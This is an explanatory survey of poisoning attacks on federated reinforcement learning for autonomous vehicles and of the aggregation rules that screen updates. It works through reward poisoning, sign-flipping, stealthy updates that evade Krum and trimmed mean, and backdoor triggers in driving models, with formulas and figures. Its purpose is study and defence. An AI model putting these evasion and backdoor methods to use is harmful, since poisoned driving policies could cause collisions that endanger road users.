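# Poisoning attacks on federated reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles, and defences that use digital twins

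## How vehicles train a shared driving policy

Federated reinforcement learning lets many vehicles learn one driving policy from their combined experience without sharing their recordings. Each vehicle uses its own experience to calculate a change to the shared policy and sends that change to a server, which combines the changes it receives and returns an improved policy to every vehicle. An attacker who controls a vehicle can poison the shared policy by sending a harmful change. When the car ahead brakes, a vehicle with a poisoned policy may accelerate instead of slowing down, and so may the rest of the fleet, because every vehicle runs the same policy. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a highway simulation in which a vehicle with an attacked policy hits the car ahead.

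### The car-following task

In that simulation, a learning vehicle drives in the middle of a line of traffic and controls only its own acceleration. The *state* is what it senses at one instant, here eight numbers: the gap to the car in front, the gap to the car behind, and the speed and acceleration of all three vehicles. The *action* is the acceleration it chooses, from braking at 12 m/s² to speeding up at 3 m/s². The *reward* is a number that scores the action. Zhang and colleagues reward every action that passes without a collision and heavily penalise a crash. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the states, actions and rewards in one run.

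The *policy* is the function that turns the state into an action. In this task it is a five-layer neural network. θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. The same terms apply to driving in general. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021), the state may include the colour of a traffic light, and a car may earn reward for getting closer to its destination. The survey also separates the true state from what the sensors pick up, since a car acts on its sensor readings and these can differ from the true state.

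Even in car-following, a vehicle has to consider more than whether the leader is braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/2a before it stops. From 30 m/s, the hardest braking the policy can choose stops the car in 37.5 metres. The car behind, which brakes at around 6 m/s² in the simulation, needs 75 metres. Full braking can therefore prevent a collision with the car ahead but cause one with the car behind, which is why the state includes the gap behind. A good action depends on all eight numbers in the state together, and nobody specifies it for each combination, so the vehicle has to learn it by trial and error.

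### The policy gradient

To compare policies, the vehicle needs a score for a whole trajectory. This is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 so that they count for less. The quality of a policy, J(θ), is its average return over all the trajectories it might produce. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to nudge θ so that J rises fastest. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, write it as

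$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau\mid\theta)\;\mathcal{R}(\tau)\,\big]$$

Here τ is a trajectory and p(τ | θ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ produces it. The term ∇ log p(τ | θ) gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the trajectory more likely, and the return R(τ) scales that change. E is the average over all trajectories that the current policy could produce. The update therefore makes good trajectories more likely, in proportion to their return.

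No vehicle can average over every possible run, so it takes a sample of B trajectories. The usual estimate, an old algorithm called REINFORCE, appears in Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, in this form (with slightly simpler symbols):

$$g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h^k\mid s_h^k)\Big]\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_h^k-c\Big]$$

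The vector g_i is vehicle i's *update*. The index k runs over the sampled trajectories and h over the time steps within each one, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The policy must be slightly random, because a vehicle that always acted the same way would have no different actions to compare. The first bracket replaces log p(τ | θ) in the earlier formula. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of how traffic responds, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The traffic terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so a vehicle can compute its update without a model of how traffic behaves.

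The constant c shifts the zero point of the scores. For example, a vehicle might sample two runs behind a braking leader. In one it slows and gets a return of 8, and in the other it accelerates, crashes and gets −20. If c is set to their average, −6, the runs get weights of +14 and −14, and the update makes slowing more likely and accelerating less likely. Reversing the sign of that update would make accelerating more likely and slowing less likely, without making the update's values look any more unusual.

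### One round of training

A round begins when the server sends the current policy to the vehicles. Each vehicle drives with it, records a batch of trajectories, computes its update by the formula above and sends the update back. The trajectories stay where they are. The server then applies an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that combines all the updates into one, and moves the policy a short way in the resulting direction. The plainest rule is the average, known as FedAvg. With n vehicles and a step size η, the server computes

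$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

and the next round starts from the new θ.

Systems differ in what agents send to the server. In Fan and colleagues' design, agents send gradients, which the server uses to update the policy. In other designs, each agent trains on its own for a while and then sends back a full set of updated parameters. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for a group of simulated robots. In both cases, the server receives the result of a computation but no direct record of the driving behind it, so it cannot simply check whether the vehicle had the experience that its update implies.

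Vehicles train together despite this exposure mostly because a single vehicle learns too slowly. A driving policy learns most from crashes and near-crashes, and one vehicle sees very few of them, so its estimate of the gradient varies widely from batch to batch. Zhang and colleagues compared solo and pooled training in their highway simulation by the *no-collision rate*, the share of test scenarios that end without a crash. An agent that trained alone reached 73.45%, while agents that pooled their updates reached between 81.41% and 85.08%, depending on the aggregation rule. All of these rates are far too low for real roads.

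Fan and colleagues prove that, with their method, the number of trajectories each agent needs to reach a given level of convergence falls by a factor proportional to K^(2/3) when K agents take part. Constants aside, ten vehicles would each need about 4.6 times fewer trajectories than one vehicle alone, and a hundred would each need about 21 times fewer. Convergence here means that the gradient has become small, so no slight change to the policy would help much, but the policy may still drive unsafely.

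The vehicles could pool their learning more directly by sending the server their raw trajectories. Fang and colleagues argue against this because there is a lot of data to send and, in some applications, it is too sensitive to share. Federated training keeps the trajectories on the vehicles, though the updates they send could still reveal private information.

### How this differs from federated learning on labelled data

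Most defences against poisoning come from ordinary federated learning, which is older and more common than the reinforcement-learning variant. In the ordinary form, each participant holds examples labelled with the right answers. Driving can be learned this way too. In *FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026), each participant has recordings of sensor data, vehicle status and navigation commands, paired with the steering, braking and throttle used at the time. The model learns to reproduce those actions. Its error on any example can be measured at once, and the examples stay the same as the model changes.

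In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so when θ changes, the vehicle drives differently, encounters different situations and records different trajectories. For example, a policy that has learned to keep long gaps will rarely encounter short ones, so it will collect little data on how to handle them. Fan and colleagues call this non-stationarity and give it as one reason why defences from supervised learning cannot be applied unchanged to reinforcement learning.

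The feedback also comes late. A vehicle that accelerates towards a slowing vehicle ahead keeps collecting its reward at every step until impact. The crash penalty then counts against the whole run, and the formula for g_i gives the same weight to the decision that caused the crash as to the harmless ones around it. The difference between them emerges only over many trajectories. Training on labelled data avoids this problem because each recorded action serves as the target for its own input.

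Both effects make honest updates noisy, and differences between the vehicles' surroundings make them vary more. Tun and colleagues studied this with eight simulated robots that had to reach a goal in a walled square, five metres on each side. The robots had the same task and reward but different environments. Under plain averaging, a robot in an empty arena had nearly stopped improving by about round 30, while a robot among dense obstacles improved throughout training, so their honest updates were quite different. Their remedy gives more weight to robots that are still improving, especially in hard environments. It raised the mean success rate to 75.5%, against 68.7% for the best existing method they tried. It relies on each robot to report its own scores from before and after training. The method held up in a test with a defective robot, but a robot that lies about its scores is a harder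 case.

A large literature on ordinary federated learning covers participants whose data differ, as they do between the cities in Lian and López's study. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they describe those participants as typically assuming that their data all come from the same distribution. Federated reinforcement learning does differ in kind, because its data depend on the policy. Its honest updates also vary more, which is only a difference of degree but may matter more for security. A server that screens for poisoned updates will usually look for odd ones, and a vehicle that has just narrowly avoided a crash is likely to send an odd update. That update carries the rare experience that the fleet pools its learning to share.

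### Variance reduction and the digital twin

Two additions to the basic round deal with these difficulties. *Variance reduction* steadies the noisy gradient with a few extra trajectories that the server samples itself. It comes in at the end of the round, after aggregation. Call the combined update μ and the policy that the server sent out θ₀. Instead of taking one step along μ, the server takes a random number of small ones. After the first of these the policy has moved to some θₙ, and μ, which the vehicles computed for θ₀, is slightly out of date. So at each small step the server runs the current policy, samples b trajectories (far fewer than a vehicle's batch) and follows a corrected direction, which Fan and colleagues write as

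$$v_n=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big[\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\,\big]+\mu,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{p(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)}$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the gradients at the new and old policies, both estimated on the same trajectories. Most of the sampling noise they share cancels, leaving an estimate of how much the gradient has changed. The weight ω corrects for sampling the trajectories from the new policy rather than the old one.

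To bring the squared length of the gradient below a small number ε, ordinary policy-gradient methods need a number of trajectories that grows as 1/ε², while for this method the number grows as 1/ε^(5/3). For ε = 0.001, again leaving out constants, that reduces the number from a million to a hundred thousand. At the first small step, however, θₙ and θ₀ are the same, so the bracket is exactly zero and the server follows μ alone. If μ is poisoned, the server's own samples do nothing to correct it at that step. Variance reduction makes an unpoisoned average more precise, but the server has to screen for poisoning earlier, when it forms μ.

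A *digital twin* is a simulation of a physical system that is kept up to date with data from that system. An ordinary driving simulator isn't updated this way, and may model a road that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues built their twin, HighwayDT, from drone recordings of traffic on a stretch of the I-695 motorway in Baltimore, and they describe it as taking in live data from the road. Vehicles use the twin mainly to collect trajectories during each training round. Each agent drives in its own copy of the simulated highway, with variations in starting positions, noise and the manoeuvres of other cars, so it can crash as often as it needs to while learning. The server also needs to sample its own trajectories, and a twin is a natural place to do this because the server is a roadside computer and cannot drive. The twin also supplies the scenarios for testing the finished policy.

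Vehicles need varied training even when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained vehicles in a single unvaried environment and then had the leading car slow down after about 100 steps. The three vehicles in the middle kept accelerating and crashed because the policy had never learned what to do, not because anyone had poisoned it. From the outside, this failure looks just like the one at the start of this section, so an investigator cannot tell from a crash alone whether the cause was sabotage or inadequate training.

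### How far practice has come

The visible industrial work on federated learning for vehicles concerns perception, the task of recognising what is on the road. *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, a 2026 article by RISE, the Swedish state research institute, presents its research with Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. The researchers aim to train camera-based detection of obstacles and other road users across many cars without moving the images to a data centre. The model learns to find objects in images through supervised learning and does not choose how to drive.

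The two organisations have several projects in this area. *Federated Fleet Learning*, a project page from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, lists SEK 5.46 million for work led by Zenseact between January 2023 and June 2026 on training models with vehicles' onboard computers. RISE's *DREAM* is a 24-month project with a budget of SEK 15.8 million, in which the company Scaleout and the national centre AI Sweden also take part. Vinnova's *DART2*, a smaller project, runs until June 2027 and uses NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE. It combines federated training with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled recordings rather than learning to drive by trial and error.

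Research on federated driving takes place in simulators. *FLAD* (2025) spread synthetic data over 50 virtual vehicles, five of them active in each round, to train a driving system built on a language model. Lian and López had their model drive in the simulator CARLA, whereas they say most earlier studies of federated driving measured prediction errors on recorded data instead. Their model successfully completed 24.7% of the test routes after a single exchange with the server. It learned from recorded actions, which is easier than reinforcement learning.

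The sources disagree about how far reinforcement learning has been deployed. Fang and colleagues write that federated reinforcement learning "has been widely deployed in real-world systems", and include autonomous driving among their examples. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes autonomous vehicles as an application whose potential has yet to be realised, and finds current methods limited in theory, scalability and privacy guarantees. The survey's description fits the rest of the evidence better. None of these papers and project pages names a manufacturer that trains a driving policy by federated reinforcement learning, and the ten agents in Zhang and colleagues' driving experiments drove only in HighwayDT.

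## How a poisoned vehicle corrupts the policy

An attacker can corrupt the experience or rewards that a vehicle uses to compute its update (*data poisoning*), or replace the update itself (*update poisoning*, which most papers call model poisoning). An attacker can also register fake participants, which doesn't require a real vehicle.

### Points of entry

Attacks that falsify rewards or surroundings require the least access. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys a device that takes part in the training, then feeds false signals to its sensors. The device's software is unaltered and runs normally on the false inputs.

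Random actions also corrupt the experience. In a test by Fan and colleagues, some agents ignore the server's policy and act at random, as a machine with a hardware fault might. They then compute their updates as though the policy had chosen those actions.

To send a crafted update, the attacker has to control the software that communicates with the server. The usual model is the *Byzantine* participant, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. It may also behave correctly in only some rounds.

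An attacker can easily add fake participants if the server doesn't check who is joining. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) points out that one computer can emulate many of them. They can attack without any data. In one such attack, each fake participant sends λ(θ′ − θ), where θ is the current shared model and θ′ is a randomly initialised model that performs no better than guessing. Each of these updates pulls the shared model towards θ′, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

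### False experience and false updates

A vehicle with poisoned data still computes its update correctly, which limits what it can send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will make an honest computation return 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send 7. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) notes that update poisoning can reproduce any data-poisoning attack.

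In reinforcement learning, this limit protects the server less than the example suggests. An attacker who alters only the rewards can change only the weight of each trajectory in g_i. The update is still a combination of the directions that the vehicle's own trajectories supply, so with 16 trajectories and thousands of parameters, the attacker cannot produce most vectors.

An attacker who can rewrite the rewards can, however, produce the exact opposite of the honest update. In the earlier example with two runs behind a braking leader, the returns were 8 for slowing and −20 for crashing, and the weights were +14 and −14. If the attacker multiplies every reward by −2.5, the returns become −20 and 50, their average becomes 15, and the weights become −35 and +35. The vehicle then correctly computes an update that is −2.5 times the honest one. A cap on the size of rewards would limit how much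 the attacker can enlarge the update but would not prevent the reversal. An attacker who can only fool a sensor has much less freedom than one who can rewrite the rewards.

### What plain averaging does with a bad update

Fan and colleagues used this same factor in their sign-flipping test. Three of ten agents compute the correct gradient, multiply it by −2.5 and send the result. Suppose that every honest update is +1 along some useful direction. The average is then

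$$\frac{7\times(+1)+3\times(-2.5)}{10}=-0.05$$

and the policy moves slightly backwards, although seven of the ten agents reported the right direction. With two attackers the average would have been +0.3. In general, a malicious fraction α that multiplies its updates by −m reverses the average when α exceeds 1/(1 + m), which for m = 2.5 is 28.6%.

A smaller number of attackers can compensate with a larger multiplier, m. A single attacker needs m above 9 among ten vehicles and above 999 among a thousand. Plain averaging puts no limit on m, so one vehicle can always reverse the averaged update, though an update that large would be easy to notice.

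Fan and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run, to test two policy-gradient methods that had no filter against bad updates. With three bad agents out of ten, both methods did worse than a single agent training alone. Random actions did the most damage, and neither method converged when the bad agents used them.

The gradient formula suggests why. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the gradient of log π with respect to *m* is (a − m)/s². As the policy settles on particular actions, *s* shrinks, and an action chosen at random produces a larger and larger update. A few broken vehicles could therefore stop a fleet from learning even without an attack.

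### Poisoning the rewards

Ma and colleagues treat reward poisoning as an optimisation problem. The attacker controls a few agents and chooses false observations Ô in place of the true ones O so as to minimise a loss on the final shared policy:

$$\min_{\hat{O}}\ \mathcal{L}_A\big(\theta^{T}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\hat{O},O)\le\epsilon$$

θᵀ is the server's policy after the last of T rounds. If the attacker just wants the policy to fail, the loss 𝓛_A is the reward that the policy earns. If the attacker wants particular behaviour, it is the distance from a chosen target policy. D measures how far the false observations depart from the true ones, and the *budget* ε caps that departure. The attacker sees only its own agents' experience and the policy that the server broadcasts, and doesn't know the rules by which the environment responds to actions.

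Nobody can solve this problem exactly over a whole training run, so the attack takes a simple step each time an agent trains:

$$\hat{r}=r-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert\nabla_r J\rVert}$$

Here r is the list of rewards from the latest experience and J is the agent's training objective. The gradient ∇_r J shows how strongly each reward affects J. The attack shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers J fastest, and dividing by the gradient's length gives the shift a length of exactly ε. If ε is 1 and the shift is spread evenly over 300 steps, each reward changes by 1/√300, or about 0.06, which is a 6% change in a task that gives 1 point per step.

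Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and so helps to judge actions. In the systems that Ma and colleagues attack, agents share the critic as well as the policy. A critic trained on false rewards can't help the attacker work out which false rewards would do the most harm, so the attacker keeps two critics. Each round, the attacker starts the public critic from the server's version, trains it on the poisoned rewards and sends it back to the server. The attacker trains the private critic on the true rewards, keeps it from round to round and never shares it. The attack was weaker when a single critic did both jobs.

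The experiments used standard control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making simulated robots walk or run. Each ran for 200 rounds of 50 local training steps, and the server used plain averaging. With a budget of 1, one attacker could spoil a system of three or four agents. When agents trained without a critic, the effect was clear in the pole-balancing task CartPole but slight in the similar InvertedPendulum. It was much stronger with PPO, a popular method that uses a critic. Randomly chosen reward changes did little against PPO.

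The proportion of attackers mattered more than the number of agents. In CartPole, the same proportion succeeded in systems of 4 to 100 agents. An attack that changes rewards only slightly needs many attackers. With a budget of 100, a single attacker could spoil a system of 100 agents, but only by distorting rewards heavily. Spread evenly over 300 steps, that budget changes each reward by about 5.8, enough to turn a reward of 1 into a penalty of nearly 5.

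Ma and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and gives more weight to policies that score well. In a two-agent system, this recovered only some of the lost performance, and the HalfCheetah task remained vulnerable.

Fang and colleagues leave reward manipulation out of their study because they consider it often impractical. For vehicles, how practical it is depends on where the reward comes from. If the car's own software computes the reward, an attacker who can change it can probably change the update too, and has little reason to poison the reward, which is the weaker attack. Reward poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who can reach the sensors or a stored log of experience, but not the software that sends updates.

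### Hiding among honest updates

An update 2.5 times as long as the others and pointing the opposite way is conspicuous. Subtler attacks begin with an estimate of what honest vehicles will send, which the attacker gets by computing honest updates on the vehicles it controls. The attack known as "a little is enough", as Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, takes the mean ḡ and standard deviation σ of those updates in each coordinate and sends

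$$g'=\bar{g}+z\sigma$$

The number z depends on how many participants are honest and how many are compromised. Suppose that z is −1 and that the honest updates have a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 3 in some coordinate. The attacker then sends −2. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie further from the mean than that, so −2 looks ordinary. Three such updates among ten lower the expected average from 1 to 0.1, and learning in that coordinate slows tenfold. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same z would lower the average only to 0.85. Noisier honest updates therefore let the attacker shift the average further without standing out, which is a second reason why Fan and colleagues rule out defences built for supervised learning.

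Other attacks send ḡ + γω, where ω is a harmful direction, such as the reverse of ḡ, and γ is as large as the attacker dares to make it. Two common versions set γ without knowing the server's aggregation rule. *MinMax* keeps the poisoned update no further from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert g'-g_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert$$

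*MinSum* limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i\lVert g'-g_i\rVert^2\le\max_j\sum_i\lVert g_j-g_i\rVert^2$$

Expanding the squares shows that the MinSum condition is the same as requiring g′ to be no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update. A server that rejects updates beyond a set distance from that mean must therefore either accept the poisoned update or reject at least one honest update.

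Garg and colleagues reach a similar result by training. Their attack, FLStealth, first trains an honest model θ_H and then a malicious one θ_B that minimises

$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B)+\mathrm{MSE}(\theta_H,\theta_B)$$

where ℓ is the driving error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' parameters. The first term rewards bad predictions, the second rewards resemblance to the honest model, and κ sets the balance. They tested it on a supervised task in which a network looks at a camera image and predicts the path that the car will follow. Four of the 40 simulated vehicles were malicious. Under trimmed mean, a rule that discards the extreme values in each coordinate before averaging, the error rose from about 3.2 to more than 3 million. It stayed at about 3.0 when the server discarded participants whose models did badly on its own test images. A model that closely resembles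 the honest ones can still drive badly, and only a test of its predictions will reveal that.

### Turning the aggregate

Most of these attacks try to move the combined update as far as possible from where it would have been. Distance alone can mislead an attacker, because a combined update that is much longer but points the same way just takes the policy further in a useful direction. The *Normalized attack* of Fang and colleagues goes after the direction instead. With A for the combined update before the attack and Â for the one after it, the attacker solves

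$$\max\ \left\lVert\frac{A}{\lVert A\rVert}-\frac{\hat{A}}{\lVert\hat{A}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. If the two directions differ by an angle φ, the expression equals 2 sin(φ/2). It is 0 when the directions are the same and has its maximum of 2 when they are opposite.

Robust aggregation rules sort and discard updates, so the attacker can't differentiate through them and searches by trial instead. It first searches for a direction. Each malicious update starts as A/‖A‖ + λΔ, where A is the average honest update and Δ has the opposite sign to A in every coordinate. For example, if A/‖A‖ is (0.6, 0.8), then Δ is (−1, −1). With λ = 0.5, the malicious update is (0.1, 0.3), which is 18 degrees away from A. With λ = 1, it is (−0.4, −0.2), which is 153 degrees away, but the server may discard it. The attacker tests values of λ on its own copy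 of the server's rule, raising λ while the combined update keeps changing direction and lowering it when the direction stops changing. It then searches for the best length in the same way.

Fang and colleagues tested the Normalized attack with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. In Cart Pole, a policy earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 500. Fan and colleagues' aggregation rule, FedPG-BR, discards updates far from the majority, but the attack still cut the score from 500 to 101.4. Older attacks that maximise distance had little effect on that rule. In the spacecraft-landing task, the Normalized attack cut the score from 219.3 to −33.3 when the server used the coordinate-wise median.

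The score of 101.4 assumes that the attacker sees every agent's update, which in a fleet would mean reading all the traffic to the server. If the attacker sees only the updates of its own nine agents, it has to estimate A from them, and the attack lowers the score to 242.6. This figure is more realistic, and the policy still loses more than half of its performance. In both cases the attacker has to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

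Fan and colleagues also tested FedPG-BR against attackers who knew how it worked. Three colluding agents out of ten estimated the mean and spread of the honest agents' updates and sent the mean plus three times the spread, which made performance only marginally worse. However, these attackers followed a fixed method, while the Normalized attack searches for updates that get past the aggregation rule. The convergence proof for FedPG-BR may still hold, because it allows for an error that grows with the share of attackers, and a policy can also converge to a bad local optimum. Fang and colleagues describe their attack as a small drift in each round that ends at such an optimum.

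### Backdoors

All the attacks so far make the policy worse in general, so a good enough test would show that something is wrong. A *backdoor* leaves ordinary performance intact and changes the behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present. Garg and colleagues write the malicious vehicle's training goal as a sum of two errors:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_H}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_B}\ell(\mu(x,y);\theta)$$

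D_H holds ordinary examples, and D_B holds those the attacker will corrupt. The function μ adds the trigger to the input x and changes the correct answer y to the one the attacker wants. Honest vehicles also minimise the first sum, so the malicious update largely matches theirs.

In Garg and colleagues' path-prediction task, the trigger was a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position. The attacker added it to 30% of each malicious vehicle's images and moved the last five of the path's 17 points to the right. If the attacker poisoned too much of the data, the updates stood out, and if they poisoned too little, the model didn't learn the trigger. Garg and colleagues then took a photograph of a road with a person beside it holding up the trigger on a computer screen. The trained model predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction. With the person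 edited out, the predicted path was reasonable.

An ordinary test would have missed this. With FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one from the server's own data, the error on normal images was 3.01 under attack and 3.04 without the attack. With the red square in the images, the error was 3.40. This gap looks small because the score averages over the whole path, and only the end of the path changes. With Multi-Krum, another defence, the gap was only 0.06, but the researchers checked its predictions and found that the backdoor still worked.

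A driving policy could hide a backdoor in the same way. The no-collision rate would change only if the trigger appeared in enough test scenarios. In the car-following task, the trigger could be a particular combination of gaps, speeds and accelerations, which another driver could produce on purpose. Dividing each of the eight inputs into just ten levels gives 100 million combinations, and ten thousand test runs of 100 steps each would visit at most 1% of them. This case is hypothetical, since the driving demonstration above used supervised learning, and Fang and colleagues leave targeted attacks on federated reinforcement learning to future work.

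Some attackers split a backdoor's trigger into pieces and train each malicious participant on one piece. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested this in 875 training runs on image classification. In models trained on pieces, a single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's effect, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who knows the whole trigger and tests only that would therefore miss several smaller triggers that also work. Splitting the trigger mattered less than the number of attackers. Adding attackers raised the success rate in all 30 configurations, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average.

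Honest participants weaken a backdoor, at least when the attacker can poison only data. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, simulated vehicles that learn to recognise malicious radio messages and average their models with their neighbours'. When a vehicle learned alone, poisoning a tenth of its training samples made the backdoor's trigger work 94% of the time. When 94 vehicles learned together, poisoning ten of them made the trigger work just over 20% of the time, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach 90%.

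### How many vehicles an attacker could control

The results above mostly assume that a large share of participants is malicious: three agents in ten for Fan and colleagues, nine in 30 for Fang and colleagues, and one in three or four for most of Ma and colleagues' tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that such shares are unrealistic for deployed systems. Based on surveys and discussions with experts, they put the practical limit at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Google's phone keyboard, which trains by federated learning, has about a billion installations. To control a quarter of them, an attacker would have to break into 250 million phones, escape detection and keep the malicious code up to date with the app, and anyone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

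Attacks had little effect when very few participants were malicious, mainly because the server picks only a few participants for each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all participants are malicious, an attacker gets into about one round in 200. On a standard image-recognition test, poisoned updates from that share of participants lowered accuracy under plain averaging from 86.6% to 82.9%.

The result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks because Shejwalkar and colleagues score an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. They also report that the model stops learning once the server selects a single update-poisoning attacker, so a model can score well and still be ruined later. A fleet drives with its latest policy, so the server would have to notice the collapse and restore an earlier version. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. Capping the length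 of each update kept the loss of accuracy below 5 percentage points over 5,000 rounds, even when 0.1% of participants sent poisoned updates.

Researchers have since looked for easier ways to control a large share of participants. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a hybrid attacker who compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and uses it to generate data for many fake participants. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which each malicious participant creates at least five fake ones. If the server counts all of them, a 4% share of the real participants becomes 20% of the total. Both methods fail if the server can verify that each participant is a real vehicle, which a manufacturer is well placed to do. *BadSampler* (2024) instead presents an attack designed for the small shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues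 consider practical.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which the infected devices never communicate with each other, so there is no control server to find or block. Each device adds a preset disturbance to its own honest update and chooses the size of the disturbance from the sequence of models that the federated learning server has broadcast. The attack got past eight defences in tests on six datasets, although a server with its own trusted data could limit the damage. The attacker still has to infect many devices, and the paper suggests doing this through malware, a widespread software flaw or a corrupted software update.

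For vehicles, the shared flaw is the most serious of these. The estimate of 0.01% makes sense if an attacker has to break into devices one at a time. But cars of the same model run the same software on the same hardware, so a method that works on one will probably work on the rest. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven flaws in CAN XL, a new standard for the network that connects a car's internal computers. Because the flaws are in the standard itself, every device that follows it inherits them. They help an attacker who already controls one of the car's computers to intercept messages or shut down other computers, but they don't provide that initial access. The standard isn't yet in wide use, and one manufacturer has released a fix.

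In a fleet with uniform software, the malicious share is likely to be either very small or very large. If it exceeds half, the fleet no longer has the *honest majority* that most screening rules assume. A share of 20–30% could still arise, for instance if one manufacturer in a joint training scheme is compromised, or if a security fix has reached only three quarters of the cars. That range is reasonable for stress-testing a defence, but it is a poor forecast of the share in a real attack. In very small systems, even one attacker is a large share. A single compromised vehicle makes up 10% of a group of ten, the size used in Zhang and colleagues' driving experiments.

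Someone who controls a quarter of a fleet could attack those cars directly, just as Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker who controls phones could simply change how the app behaves. Poisoning the policy has two advantages over a direct attack. It reaches cars that the attacker never broke into, and it can outlast the break-in. Garg and colleagues note that a backdoor that gets past the defences in a single round is then present in the model that every vehicle receives. Removing the malware from the infected cars would not remove the backdoor from the policy.

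## How a server screens updates without a digital twin

A server can limit the damage from poisoned updates by replacing the plain average with a stricter aggregation rule. Most such rules compare the vehicles' updates with each other and give little or no weight to unusual ones, so they work only when most vehicles are honest.

### Three rules and seven vehicles

Suppose seven vehicles each send an update for one parameter of the policy. Five honest vehicles send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. Two attackers each send −8. The plain average of all seven is −1.57, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

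The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 0.9. The *trimmed mean* drops the k highest and k lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With k = 2, it drops both attackers' values along with 1.2 and 1.4, and returns 0.8. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved error bounds for both rules, assuming that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. For the trimmed mean, k must be at least the number of attackers, which the server has to guess.

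*Krum*, a rule from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, treats each update as a whole and picks a single one. With n vehicles and at most f attackers, each update gets the score

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2$$

where N_i is the set of the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. The lowest score wins. With seven vehicles and f = 2, each update has three neighbours. The value 1.2 lies 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 from its neighbours, which gives the lowest score, 0.17, so the server uses 1.2. Each −8 has a perfect match in the other, but its two remaining neighbours are honest and far away, and it scores 151. The limit on neighbours is essential. If the score covered all the updates, one attacker could send a huge value to drag the centre of the group away, and a second could win by sitting at the new centre.

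These rules handle −8 well, but the attackers can do better by copying the lowest honest value, 0.5. The median and the trimmed mean do not change, because they depend on how many low values there are, not how low they are. Krum now picks 0.5, because three vehicles send exactly that value. The last column of the table shows the same attack when the honest values are spread ten times as widely around the same average, at −4, 0, 1, 3 and 5.

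| Rule | Attackers send −8 | Attackers copy the lowest honest value | Same attack, honest values ten times more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.57 | 0.86 | −0.43 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 0.5 | −4 |

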